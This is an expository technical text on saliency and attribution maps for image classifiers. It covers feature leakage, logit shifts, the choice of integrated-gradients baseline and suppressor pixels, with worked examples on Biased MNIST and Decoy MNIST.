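Shah and colleagues then proved that leakage occurs in a simplified setting. Each example has d blocks of numbers. One block, always in the first half, carries a fixed pattern multiplied by +1 or −1 according to the class, and the others contain only weak noise. The theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer, in the limit of infinite width. If training converges in this limit, it reaches a maximum-margin classifier, one that separates the two classes by as much as possible for weights of a given size. Shah and colleagues show that there is a maximum-margin classifier whose loss gradient, for every example, has the same non-zero size in every block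 of the first half and is zero throughout the second half. The map correctly excludes blocks that never carry the pattern, but it doesn't show which block carries it in a particular example. The theorem doesn't show that every trained network behaves this way, but in an experiment with 10,000 hidden units, the ordinary network did spread its gradient evenly.

For example, in the smallest version of this dataset, each input has ten numbers, all zero except for a +1 or −1 in one of the first five places. The class is the sign of that number. A classifier that adds up the first five numbers is always correct, and its gradient is 1 in all five places. An equally accurate classifier could set any number smaller than 0.5 in size to zero, reduce the size of any larger number by 0.5, and then add up the results. Its gradient would be zero everywhere except at the nonzero number.

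Adversarial training favours the classifier with the threshold. Suppose an attacker can change every number by up to 0.35, the limit Shah and colleagues used to train their robust network. If the signal is +1, the attacker can lower all five numbers and bring the plain sum from 1 down to −0.75, which changes the answer. The threshold removes the four small changes, so the other classifier's output only falls from 0.5 to 0.15. This calculation fits their finding that the robust network's gradient was concentrated on the signal.

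It is debatable whether leakage is an error. A digit in the null block's place would affect the output, so a map of sensitivity arguably should highlight that position. Google PAIR takes this view of a classifier that identifies cats by a watermark in the corner, where a faithful map might be expected to highlight the corner even when the watermark is absent. The maps generally did so, though less clearly. When only half of the cats in training had watermarks, the model mistook some unmarked cats for dogs, and few of the maps for those cats highlighted the corner. Shah and colleagues accept that leakage seems natural in hindsight but point out that people use these maps to find the relevant parts of a particular picture. Someone looking at a bright null block would conclude that the patch of lines mattered.

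The patch may have influenced the output slightly, even though removing it almost never changed the prediction. Shah and colleagues found leakage in five other attribution methods, including integrated gradients and occlusion. Occlusion measures how the output changes when part of the image is covered, so a bright null block in an occlusion map suggests that the patch had some effect. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) define feature leakage as a classifier's reliance on uninformative artefacts, and they try to correct it by editing the classifier's weights. They therefore blame the network for what Shah and colleagues regard as a defect of the map. A bright null block alone cannot show whether the network or the map is at fault.

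### Leakage when the cue fills the background

In Biased MNIST, colour fills the whole background, and the digit's stroke is in a different place in each image. A pixel under the stroke of one 3 is therefore coloured background in many other training images. If leakage works as it does in BlockMNIST, a network that uses colour should be sensitive to the pixels under the stroke as well as to those around it. The linear colour classifier is the extreme case because it is equally sensitive to every pixel.

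Leakage can also make background pixels bright in the saliency map of a classifier that uses only shape. Two extra strokes on the left would turn a 3 into an 8, so a network that distinguishes the two by shape should be sensitive to the pixels there, even though they are plain blue in this image. Bright pixels on the digit or in the background are therefore compatible with reliance on either colour or shape.

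DiffROAR would not help much here. Shah and colleagues note that it is uninformative when every input value carries the same information, because no ranking is then better than another. This is nearly true of the background of a Biased MNIST image. Even 5% of the input values is 118 numbers, and a network could learn the colour from almost any 118 that include enough of the background. Unless one of the two selections DiffROAR compares falls mainly on the stroke, both retrained networks would classify nearly all biased images correctly, and DiffROAR would be near zero whether the map was good or bad.

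### Whether adversarial training solves the problem

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) confirms, on Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a small set of photographs, that adversarial training makes saliency maps sparser, with fewer bright pixels, and more stable when random noise is added to the image. However, the sharper maps are sometimes brittle. Smoothing the activity inside the network during adversarial training improved stability without making the maps less faithful, as measured by the ROAD test.

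Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, offer a mathematical reason why adversarial training produces sparse maps. They study networks with one hidden layer and a training objective that closely resembles adversarial training. As the data and the network grow and the permitted changes to the input shrink at suitable rates, the trained networks approach a classifier that has the smallest combined value of two penalties among all classifiers with the highest possible accuracy. One penalty is the average ℓ₁ norm of the gradient (the sum of the absolute derivatives), and the other measures the classifier's complexity. Penalties on an ℓ₁ norm are known to push many values to exactly zero.

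This explains why the maps are sparse, but it doesn't show that the bright pixels are the right ones. It also gives little reason to expect a sparse map when the cue fills the background. Ignoring the stroke, a linear classifier could take the colour from one corner pixel or average it over all 784 pixels. The gradient's ℓ₁ norm is the same in both cases, since 784 derivatives of 1/784 add up to 1. For linear classifiers, Lunk and colleagues' complexity measure is the Euclidean length of the gradient, which is 28 times smaller for the average. Together, the two penalties therefore favour the flat map that averaging produces.

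Adversarial training produces a different network, whose maps cannot show what the original network relied on. The new network may also still rely on colour, because adversarial training guards only against small changes to pixel values. Repainting a pure blue background red is a much larger change, since it shifts the red and blue channels by their full range at every background pixel.

### Adding the same function to every logit

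A separate problem affects any map made from a single logit. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, imagine adding the same function g(x) to all the logits of a classifier. The probabilities do not change, because

exp(zₖ + g) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + g) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Adding any differentiable function g of the input image to every logit leaves the classifier's predictions, probabilities and losses unchanged, provided g is the same for every class. But it changes the gradient of each logit from ∇zₖ to ∇zₖ + ∇g.

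In Biased MNIST, the function g added to every logit could be a large multiple of the sum over all pixels of max(0, red + green + blue − 2). Its gradient is zero wherever the three values add up to less than 2, which includes pure red, green and blue, and it is large on white pixels. Adding g to every logit of a linear colour classifier would turn its flat map into a bright image of the digit without changing the classifier's predictions.

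Even if nobody deliberately adds such functions to a real network, the training loss doesn't determine what its logits have in common, because the loss depends on the logits only through the probabilities. Other influences, such as the architecture and penalties on large weights, must determine it. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore ask why real logit gradients look so orderly when they could look like anything. They hypothesise that a classifier's logits also act as a rough model of what the images of each class look like. If we read exp(zₖ(x)) as an unnormalised probability density over images of class k, the logit gradient points towards images more typical of that class.

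They tested this by training networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra term in the loss that made the implied density either more or less like the real data. They then replaced the pixels that each gradient map ranked as least relevant and measured how well the network kept its accuracy. Maps from the networks with densities closer to the real data did best, and those from the network with a density further from it did worst. Maps from the closer-density networks were even better than the ordinary network's own maps at finding pixels that the ordinary network could do without. This result is hard to explain if a logit gradient mainly reflects how one particular network tells classes apart.

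In Biased MNIST, typical images of a 3 have a white 3-shaped stroke on a blue background. If the hypothesis is right, the gradient of z₃ could therefore reflect both the stroke and the colour, even if colour alone decides the label. This would be another way for a bright digit to appear in the map without the classifier relying on shape, though it is an extrapolation from photographs.

Some maps are unaffected by the shift because g cancels before the gradient is taken. One is the gradient of the loss for class k, −log pₖ, which depends only on the probabilities. Another is the gradient of the difference between two logits, since (z₃ + g) − (z₇ + g) = z₃ − z₇.

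| Quantity differentiated | Does adding g to every logit change the map? | Does the gradient fade when the network is confident? |
|---|---|---|
| One logit, zₖ | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Probability, pₖ | No | Yes |
| Loss, −log pₖ | No | Yes |
| Difference between two logits, zₖ − zⱼ | No | Not necessarily |

Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise can dominate the loss gradient when the network is confident. They also show that adding a very fine ripple to the loss can change its gradient greatly while barely changing its value. A ripple with a height of 0.001 and a frequency of 10,000 has slopes of up to 10. A ripple can also be added to a difference between logits, so its gradient is not necessarily meaningful even though the shift does not affect it.

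The shift also affects the recolouring test when it uses a single logit, because g may change with the colour. Srinivas and Fleuret make a similar point about tests that delete pixels, and recommend recording changes in probability or accuracy instead of logits. For recolouring, the difference between two logits is also safe. For example, the test can recolour a 3 from blue to red, the colour assigned to 7, and measure the change in z₃ − z₇. Adding the same function to both logits does not affect this result.

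Switching to one of these quantities does not fix the other faults of gradient maps. The ResNets trained on photographs failed the DiffROAR test with loss gradients too, and the leakage theorem is about loss gradients. For the network with one-pixel filters, the maps of a white digit on a uniform background will also generally still show the digit's silhouette. The gradient of z₃ − z₇ at a pixel still depends only on that pixel's colour. The gradients of the probability and the loss also depend on the ten probabilities, but these are the same for every pixel in the picture. Each map therefore has at most two values, one for the digit and one for the background.

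## What integrated gradients measure and how the baseline changes the answer

The threshold classifier in the previous section depended heavily on colour but had almost no gradient on a blue picture. Integrated gradients (IG) avoids this problem by averaging the gradient over a series of pictures from a baseline to the picture being explained. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method and suggested a black baseline for images, which many people use by default. On Biased MNIST, the choice of baseline can determine whether the attribution map highlights the digit or the background.

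### The formula and its axioms

For a picture x, a baseline x′ and a logit z, the score of input value i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂z(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

As α rises from 0 to 1, the picture x′ + α(x − x′) changes steadily from the baseline x′ into x. The integral is the average derivative over these intermediate pictures, and the factor in front is how much the input value changes from x′ to x.

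The scores have a known total. By the chain rule, adding up each derivative times the change in its input value gives the rate at which the logit changes with α. Integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives the whole change in the logit:

Σᵢ IGᵢ = z(x) − z(x′).

This property, called completeness, means that IG divides up the difference between two logits. For the threshold classifier, the logit is almost 0 on a black picture and almost 10 on the blue one, so the scores add up to almost 10 even though the gradient at the blue picture is close to zero. Only the blue channel gets nonzero scores, and white and pure blue have the same blue value, so every pixel gets an equal share and the map is flat.

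Sundararajan and colleagues chose to argue from axioms because every experimental test they could think of failed to separate a bad attribution method from a misbehaving network or the side effects of altering the picture. Under their sensitivity axiom, if the picture and the baseline differ in only one input value and produce different outputs, that value must receive a non-zero score. Plain gradients violate this axiom when a function has levelled off. Implementation invariance requires the same scores for two networks that return the same output for every input. Integrated gradients also gives a score of zero to any input value that does not affect the output, and its scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their separate scores.

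Many other routes from the baseline to the picture would also satisfy all of these axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line by adding a symmetry axiom, which requires two interchangeable inputs to score equally if they have the same value in the baseline and the same value in the picture. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, cite published counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims and instead offer four new sets of axioms, each of which singles out IG within a class of methods.

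Attribution methods that satisfy reasonable axioms can still disagree. Suppose a function returns the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). IG gives all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the path. The Shapley-Shubik method, which comes from economics, switches the numbers from their baseline values to their final values one at a time, averages over both orders, and gives each number half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. A more serious problem for Biased MNIST is that the axioms hold for any baseline, so they can't be used to choose one.

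### Computing the integral

Software replaces the integral with an average over evenly spaced pictures on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend checking that the scores add up to the difference between the two logits and adding steps if they don't.

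For the threshold classifier and a black baseline, the correct total is 10.00. One step gives 0.009, two give 25.0, five give 8.6 and ten give 10.02. The errors are large with few steps because almost all of the change happens in a short stretch of the path, which a coarse average either misses or counts too heavily. Matching the correct total shows that the arithmetic is accurate for the chosen baseline, but not that the baseline was a good choice.

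### Input values that match the baseline

The formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so an input value that equals its baseline value scores zero, however much the network depends on it. With a black baseline, a pure red background can score only in the red channel, because its green and blue values are zero, the same as the baseline's. If a network recognises red partly by the absence of green and blue, the background's IG scores don't reflect that absence.

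Integrated gradients give a feature no credit when its value equals the baseline. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) give the example of a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar is zero and the baseline is also zero, blood sugar gets no credit for the alarm. They also trained a network on a variant of Decoy MNIST, in which the brightness of a patch in the top left corner gives away the digit, from black for 0 to white for 9. When they used training images as baselines, the maps highlighted the patch, and removing it from test images confirmed that the network relied on it heavily. With a black baseline, the patch would have scored zero in every picture of a 0, because the patch is also black in those pictures.

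Brocki and Chung (2020) measured the same effect in *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps*. They added black boxes to a random half of 4,000 photographs and trained a classifier to detect the boxes, which it did with 99.8% accuracy. Only the boxes were relevant to this task, yet every score inside them was exactly zero. They used Rectified Gradients, not IG, but its last step also multiplies each score by the pixel value, as IG does when the baseline is black.

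Many programs shift pixel values from [0, 1] to [−0.5, 0.5] before passing them to the network. An array of zeros then represents mid-grey instead of black, so mid-grey pixels, not black ones, receive zero attribution. Anyone who reports a "zero baseline" should therefore say which colour it was.

### One colour classifier and four baselines

A small example shows how much depends on this choice. The picture has 784 pixels, 150 of them white stroke and 634 pure red background. The linear classifier from the previous section computes its logit as the mean red value minus the mean green and mean blue values. The mean red value is 1, and the mean green and blue values are each 150/784, so the logit is 0.617.

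The classifier's derivatives are 1/784 for red and −1/784 for green and blue on every picture, so each channel's score is its derivative times its difference from the baseline. Against black, a background pixel differs by 1 in red only, so it scores 1/784. A stroke pixel differs by 1 in all three channels, so its total score is 1/784 − 1/784 − 1/784 = −1/784. Multiplying these scores by the number of pixels of each kind gives the first row of the table. The other rows are calculated in the same way.

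| Baseline | Logit of the baseline | Background total | Digit total | Sum of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All black | 0 | +0.809 | −0.191 | 0.617 |
| All white | −1 | +1.617 | 0 | 1.617 |
| The same digit on green | −1 | +1.617 | 0 | 1.617 |
| Plain red, no digit | 1 | 0 | −0.383 | −0.383 |

The classifier, the picture and the method are the same in every row, and the classifier uses only colour. The map highlights only the background when the baseline is white or green, and only the digit when the baseline is plain red.

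With a black baseline, the map's appearance depends on how the software combines the colour channels. If it keeps the signs, the background is positive and the digit is negative. Sturmfels and colleagues add the three channels and then take the absolute value, which makes every pixel in this example equally bright, so the digit disappears. Taking the absolute value of each channel before adding gives 3/784 for a stroke pixel and 1/784 for a background pixel, so the digit is three times as bright as its surroundings. A viewer could easily conclude from this map that the classifier recognises shapes.

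The white and green baselines give identical maps when the channels are summed to one number per pixel, but the attribution falls on different channels. Going from white to red lowers green and blue, while going from green to red raises red and lowers green.

The pattern also appears in nonlinear classifiers. In Bahng and colleagues' network with one-pixel filters, each logit is a constant plus the average of a function φ of pixel colour over the image's 784 pixels. Pixel p's IG attribution, summed over the three colour channels, is exactly (φ(xₚ) − φ(x′ₚ))/784. With a black baseline, the map usually shows the digit's silhouette, as the gradient map did. When the baseline is the same digit on a green background, every stroke pixel scores zero.

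Measures that summarise where the scores fall also depend on the baseline. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) computes the percentage of attribution that falls on the background of ordinary photographs, and treats a lower percentage as a sign that a network relies less on spurious cues. In the worked example, the background's share of the absolute scores is 100% with a white or green baseline and 0% with a plain red one. With a black baseline, it is 81% or 58%, depending on whether the channels are added before or after taking absolute values. The paper compares networks with one another, which is safer than interpreting a single percentage, and reports similar results with other attribution methods. But such a percentage means little unless the baseline is stated with it.

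### Each baseline asks a different question

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, sum up the role of the baseline as "Compared to what?" *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), which tests attribution methods on a simple weather-like system, treats dependence on the baseline as a possible advantage because an explicit baseline "states the question being asked".

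In the worked example, integrated gradients with the green baseline measure how the logit changes when the background goes from green to red and the digit stays the same. By completeness, the attributions sum to z(digit on red) − z(digit on green) = 1.617. This sum is the effect of recolouring, which is how reliance on colour was defined earlier. Baselines with other replacement colours measure other changes. If yellow were one of the ten colours, a yellow baseline would give only 0.809, because red and yellow have the same red value and differ only in green.

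With the plain red baseline, the total attribution is the change in the logit from drawing a white 3 on a red picture. It is −0.383 because the stroke covers red pixels with white ones. Any other white shape with 150 pixels would have the same effect, so a non-zero total from a digit-removed baseline doesn't show that the classifier recognises a 3. A baseline with a 7 of equal area in place of the 3 would test shape better. The total would then be zero for this classifier, although pixels that belong to only one of the two digits would still have non-zero scores.

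A recoloured baseline also makes the location of the scores uninformative. The stroke is the same in both pictures, so it must score zero, and any nonzero scores must fall on the background. This is true even of a classifier that uses only shape, but its scores add up to nearly zero because recolouring barely changes its output. Heat map software that rescales each map to its brightest pixel removes this total, so it has to be reported as a number.

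Running the network on both pictures and subtracting the outputs gives that number without computing a gradient. IG also divides the effect among the background pixels, which would distinguish a classifier that uses one corner pixel from one that averages the whole background. As with gradient maps, explaining the difference between two logits, such as z₃ − z₇, is safer than explaining a single logit.

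### The case for black

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted a baseline that conveys a complete absence of signal, so that whatever the map highlights comes from the picture, not the baseline. They also advise checking that the network's score for the baseline is close to zero, so that the attributions can be read as dividing up the prediction. They argue that a black image meets both conditions for a network that recognises objects.

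Neither condition transfers well to Biased MNIST. A black image has no digit, but its background is still a colour, and a network that uses colour may respond to it. The ten class probabilities also add up to 1 on any image, so at least one class must have a probability of 10% or more on black. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the large photograph collection they used, that minimum is 0.1%. A near-zero logit isn't good evidence of a neutral baseline either, because adding a constant to all ten logits would change it without affecting the predictions.

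Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, argue for a black baseline on different grounds. They say that every measurement needs a reference point and that zero is the natural one for pixel values, just as people measure a car's speed relative to the road. They concede that an object detector still produces boxes and class scores for an all-black image, and they use those outputs as the reference for its other outputs. This is consistent, and it makes maps from different studies easier to compare. But the zero of the pixel scale is a convention. If a file format used 0 for the brightest value, the same argument would lead to a white baseline, and the digit in the worked example would score 0 instead of −0.191.

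### Whether the cue has to be known in advance

One objection to the recoloured baseline is that it can only confirm a suspicion. Someone has to suspect colour already and be able to change it without changing anything else. A black baseline requires neither, which matters because people often use attribution maps when they don't know what a network has learned.

Sundararajan and colleagues made two such discoveries with IG. They applied it with an all-zero baseline to a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need. The network treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question, which nobody is likely to have thought of testing. In a chemistry network, IG gave identical scores to atoms with different neighbours, which led the researchers to a flaw in the architecture.

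However, those cases were easier than Biased MNIST because each word is a separate input, so a high score for "charles" identifies the cue. A high score for a red pixel could reflect its colour, its brightness or its place beside a stroke, and deciding which requires a hypothesis and a comparison that isolates it. The generic baseline is useful for finding possible explanations, and the recoloured baseline is useful for testing one of them, colour. Testing colour would not reveal a second shortcut, such as stroke thickness, so the objection is correct on that point. The objection is weaker in fairness research because the sensitive attribute is known from the start, although that attribute is harder to change by itself.

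Some methods need only class labels to choose a baseline. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains classifiers of microscope slides and takes the baseline for a tumour slide from slides without tumours. It rejects the usual choices on the grounds that zeros may have an unintended meaning, the dataset mean favours the most common class, and random samples may come from the same class as the input. *GANMEX*, which describes baseline selection as typically an afterthought, uses a network trained to generate realistic images to explain why a classifier chose one class over another.

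A baseline from another class would not separate the effects of colour and shape in Biased MNIST. At ρ = 0.999, nearly every image of a 7 has the colour assigned to 7, so using one as the baseline for a 3 changes both cues. The total attribution would be large whether the classifier used only colour or only shape. Distinguishing these classifiers requires a baseline that changes one cue and keeps the other, and few such images occur in the training set. An experimenter can easily create such images, so pairs of baselines are useful for testing which cue a classifier relies on.

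### Blurred, random and averaged baselines

Sturmfels and colleagues compare several alternatives that avoid a single fixed colour. Each can be worked out for the linear colour classifier.

The maximum distance baseline sets every input value to 0 or 1, whichever is farther from its value in the picture, so no value can match its baseline. For a white digit on red, the baseline is a black digit on cyan, and the totals are +2.426 for the background and −0.191 for the digit. Sturmfels and colleagues object that such a baseline doesn't represent missing information, because it contains a lot of information about the original picture. Here, it arbitrarily recolours both the digit and the background.

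A blurred copy of the picture seems a more natural way to represent missing detail, but using it as the baseline can hide a complete reliance on colour and highlight the digit instead. Blurring a flat red area leaves it red, so background pixels far from the stroke score zero. In the extreme case, blurring turns the whole picture a uniform pink with the same average colour as the original. The classifier uses only average colour, so its logit stays at 0.617 and the scores must add up to zero. The background scores total +0.309 and the digit scores −0.309, and each digit pixel is about four times as bright in the map as a background pixel.

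Yet blurring can do very well in tests on photographs. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested IG on 500 ImageNet photographs with DiffID, which scores a map higher if restoring its top-ranked pixels raises the prediction quickly and deleting them lowers it quickly. IG scored 0.156 with a baseline of zeros, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy. The paper proposes a method whose DiffID score varies much less between baselines, from 0.314 to 0.345, and presents this as an advantage. Consistent scores are useful if all three baselines are meant to represent missing information. But the maps themselves should change when a new baseline changes the question, since the correct totals in the worked example range from −0.383 to 1.617.

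The baseline can also be random noise. With a single noisy baseline, any pixel whose value happens to match the noise gets a score of zero, so Sturmfels and colleagues recommend averaging over many baselines. Expected gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues, does this with baselines drawn from any chosen distribution, often the training images. The scores then add up to the picture's logit minus the average logit of the baselines. According to *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a different kind of path, this averaging makes maps more stable and less dependent on any one baseline.

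For a linear classifier, however, averaging the maps from several baselines gives the same map as using the average baseline image. Uniform noise averages to mid-grey, and with that baseline the background scores +1.213 and the digit −0.096. Averaging also makes it harder to state what is being compared. If the baselines for a blue 3 come from a training set with ρ = 0.999, about nine in ten show a different digit on a different colour, and most of the rest show another 3 on blue. The average therefore mixes the effects of colour, shape and handwriting.

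Averaging over baselines that show the same handwritten 3 on each of the nine other colours makes the total attribution easy to interpret, because it is the average effect of replacing the colour. The nine separate totals are still worth keeping, since opposite effects can cancel in the average. If blue raises the logit by 2 compared with red and lowers it by 2 compared with green, those two effects average to zero, although the classifier responds to colour in both cases.

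The published evidence does not favour one baseline for every purpose. Sturmfels and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 correctly classified photographs and measured how fast the logit fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline also did well, especially when they removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that a baseline scores better partly because it matches the method of removal. They do not conclude which baseline is best. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) criticises expected gradients for often exaggerating the importance of irrelevant background. Applying that criticism to Biased MNIST would assume that the background is irrelevant to the network, which is what the map is supposed to test.

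### Pictures on the path that resemble no real image

The pictures along the path may be unrealistic even when both ends are realistic. Halfway from green to red, the background is a dark yellow that may not be one of the ten training colours. Halfway from a black baseline to a red picture with a white digit, the background is dark red and the digit is grey. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that the Shapley-Shubik method might produce artefacts because it combines picture and baseline in ways unlike anything seen in training. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that IG's blended pictures are also outside the training distribution.

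Completeness means that the total attribution depends only on the model's outputs at the two ends of the path. With a recoloured baseline, strange model behaviour between those ends can therefore affect how IG divides the total among the pixels, but not the total itself. The total is less reliable with a black baseline, because one end of the path is then an image that never occurs in the dataset.

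IG can divide the total among pixels in a badly misleading way. Suppose we add to the linear logit a term equal to 10 times the difference between the red values of the top left and top right pixels. Both pixels always belong to the flat background, so the term is zero on every image in the dataset and on every picture between green and red. But its derivatives are 10 and −10, so IG from green adds 10 to the score of one corner and subtracts 10 from the other, while each remaining background pixel scores 0.0026. A heat map would show two bright dots, even though the total is still 1.617 and the classifier's output is unchanged on every image in the dataset. A trained network is unlikely to contain such an extreme term, but we cannot rule it out from the training images, because none of them has corners of different colours.

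Other methods change the path. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) moves the least important pixels first instead of moving all of them together, and its map of a flower pot has less noise outside the pot. Sarpong and Commey note that this method satisfies completeness but not the symmetry axiom. A different path would still leave the two bright dots if every picture along it had a flat background, because both derivatives are constant and both pixels make the same change from green to red. On Biased MNIST, less attribution outside the object is not a reliable sign of a better map, because a network that relies on colour may be using the pixels outside the digit.

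## Whether the location of attribution can separate colour from shape

An attribution map scores locations in an image, but a single pixel can carry information about both colour and shape. A bright area of the map therefore identifies one cue only if the other cue lies elsewhere. One can check whether a dataset meets this condition by changing each cue in turn, with the other held fixed, and recording which pixels change. If the two sets of pixels overlap, the location of a bright area can't by itself show which cue the network uses.

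### Three places for a shortcut

Decoy MNIST meets the condition. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) made it for *Right for the Right Reasons* by adding a grey patch, 4 by 4 pixels, to a randomly chosen corner of each MNIST image. In the training images, the patch has brightness 255 − 25y out of 255, where y is the digit, so its shade identifies the digit. In the test images, the shade is random. A small network that scored 96% on ordinary MNIST test images scored 55% on the Decoy MNIST test images, despite 99.6% accuracy in training.

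The network labelled one test image of a 7 as a 3, and its gradient map highlighted the patch in the corner. LIME, which alters parts of an image and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in output, highlighted it too. Handwritten digits hardly ever reach the corners, so the patch's shade is the only useful information there. A map that highlights the corner is therefore good evidence that the network uses the shade.

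Location can even separate two colour cues. Ross and colleagues also made 5 by 5 pixel images that a network could classify by checking either whether the four corners had the same colour or whether the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. Gradient maps highlighted the corners, which showed that the network had learned the corner rule.

Biased MNIST does not meet the condition because changing the colour and changing the shape affect some of the same pixels. Repainting the background of a 3 changes every background pixel, and turning the 3 into an 8 makes some of those background pixels on the left white. Colored MNIST, which has a coloured stroke on black, has the same problem because the stroke contains both cues.

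| Dataset | Pixels that change with the shortcut | Pixels that change with the digit | What a bright area could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | The corner patch | The stroke and some of its surroundings | Whether the output depends on the patch or on the digit |
| Biased MNIST | The whole background | The stroke and some of the background | That the output depends on those pixels, through colour, shape or both |
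| Colored MNIST | The stroke | The stroke and some of the black background | That the output depends on those pixels, through colour, shape or both |

In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023), "Decoy-MNIST" instead refers to images with a colour cue beside the digit, on a randomly chosen side. The two cues are still in separate pixels, but the paper warns that its results differ from earlier ones, probably because of the different layout.

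### From a bright digit to shape

People who see a bright digit in an attribution map for a Biased MNIST image often conclude that the network uses shape. They first infer from the brightness that the output depends on the stroke pixels. Then, because the colour is in the background, they infer that the output depends on how those pixels are arranged.

The first step is reasonable for a gradient map, but the second fails, because the colour-only network with one-pixel filters also produced a silhouette. The map scores each pixel but not how the pixels are arranged, so it can't distinguish that network from one that recognises the shape of a 3.

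The inference is even weaker for Colored MNIST. Integrated gradients (IG) with a black baseline always assigns zero attribution to the black background, so only the digit's stroke can receive any attribution, whatever the network has learned.

### From a bright background to colour

A bright background in the attribution map does not show that the classifier uses colour, either. It may well mean that the output depends on the background pixels, but a classifier that uses shape also needs some of them, for instance to tell a 3 from an 8.

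For example, let p be a pixel on the left that is background in a 3 and white in an 8, and let q be a corner pixel that is background in both. Let v be the sum of a pixel's red, green and blue values, which is 3 for white and less for any background colour. A classifier could use v_q − v_p as its logit for 3. This is zero for a 3 on any background, because p and q have the same colour, and negative for an 8, because p is white and q is not.

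Recolouring the background of a 3 changes v_p and v_q equally, so the logit stays at zero. The logit's derivatives are −1 at p, +1 at q and zero elsewhere, so the entire gradient map of a 3 lies on the background. Someone who took the map's bright background as a sign of reliance on colour would be wrong about every image of a 3. For an 8, the colour affects the size of the logit but not its sign.

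Trained networks also respond to empty areas around a digit. On Decoy MNIST, Ross and colleagues found that gradient maps sometimes highlighted dark pixels outside the digit where an added line would reinforce the digit or turn it into another one. They also trained further networks, penalising each for large gradients where the earlier networks' gradients had been largest. In many cases, these networks gave a digit a higher probability when its distinctive strokes were extended and a lower one when unrelated dark areas were filled in. Sensitivity to the background is therefore a normal part of recognising shapes.

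### Background pixels that cancel colour

The corner pixel q is always background, so it carries no information about shape. The classifier uses it only to remove the effect of colour from p. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, call such an input a suppressor. A suppressor is statistically independent of the label but affects another input that does carry information about the label. The affected input is a collider, because both the label and the suppressor influence it. The best possible model has to use the suppressor to remove the suppressor's effect from the collider.

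Suppose a stroke pixel's value is a signal plus the background colour, a background pixel's value is the colour alone, and the colour is independent of the label. The model subtracts the second value from the first:

output = (signal + colour) − colour = signal.

With a signal of 0.4 and a colour of 0.6, the stroke pixel is 1.0 and the background pixel is 0.6. The output's derivatives with respect to these pixels are +1 and −1, so integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives them scores of 1.0 and −0.6, which add up to the output, 0.4. If the colour falls to 0.2, the output is still 0.4, but the scores become 0.6 and −0.2. The map therefore changes with the colour even though the output does not.

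In a heat map of absolute values, the background accounts for 37.5% of the total for the first colour and 25% for the second. Using this share to measure reliance on colour would give two different positive values, but the correct value is zero.

The example simplifies by adding the stroke to the background colour. In Biased MNIST, a white stroke pixel replaces the background, so it contains no colour to subtract. Grey edge pixels are a closer match if the dataset blends them with the background. A pixel that is half stroke and half background has the value 0.5 + 0.5c in a channel where the background's value is c, and a network would need c to calculate how much of the pixel is stroke.

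### Whether a suppressor should count as important

Researchers disagree about whether the score of −0.6 is a mistake. Haufe and colleagues showed in 2014 that good models use suppressors. Wilming and colleagues proposed in 2022 that a feature can be important only if it has a statistical association with the label. A suppressor has no such association, so its score should be zero under this condition. According to Clark and colleagues, popular attribution methods systematically violate the condition, and more recent work extends this finding to nonlinear settings.

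The practical case for the condition is that people use attribution maps to find shortcuts, and a suppressor looks just like a shortcut in a map. The two need opposite responses, because a shortcut can make a network fail when the data change, whereas a suppressor often helps it. In the example, a developer who saw the −0.6 and removed the background pixel to stop the network relying on colour would be left with signal + colour, which does rely on it.

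One could reply that attribution should describe the features a model uses, whether or not they carry information about the label. Ross and colleagues define an explanation as reliable information about the model's "implicit decision rules", and by that definition the background pixel should get a non-zero score. Changing that pixel alone from 0.6 to 0.2 would raise the output from 0.4 to 0.8, so a map that gave it zero would leave out part of the calculation. Clark and colleagues accept that scores for suppressors could reflect what a model has learned, but they object that such scores don't help people find faults.

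Both positions are reasonable, but the association condition doesn't solve the problem for Biased MNIST. At ρ = 0.999, the background colour is strongly associated with the label, so it meets the condition whether or not the network uses it. The condition is necessary for importance but not sufficient, so meeting it doesn't show whether a bright background in an attribution map is a fault. On the unbiased test set, colour and digit are independent, so the condition would rule out the background even for a network that classifies entirely by colour.

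Testing whether a classifier relies on colour requires changing the colour everywhere it occurs. In the additive example, raising the colour from 0.2 to 0.6 raises both pixel values by 0.4, and the effects on the output cancel. IG with the first picture as its baseline gives the two pixels scores of +0.4 and −0.4. Either score alone suggests that colour matters, but their sum is zero, which correctly shows that it does not.

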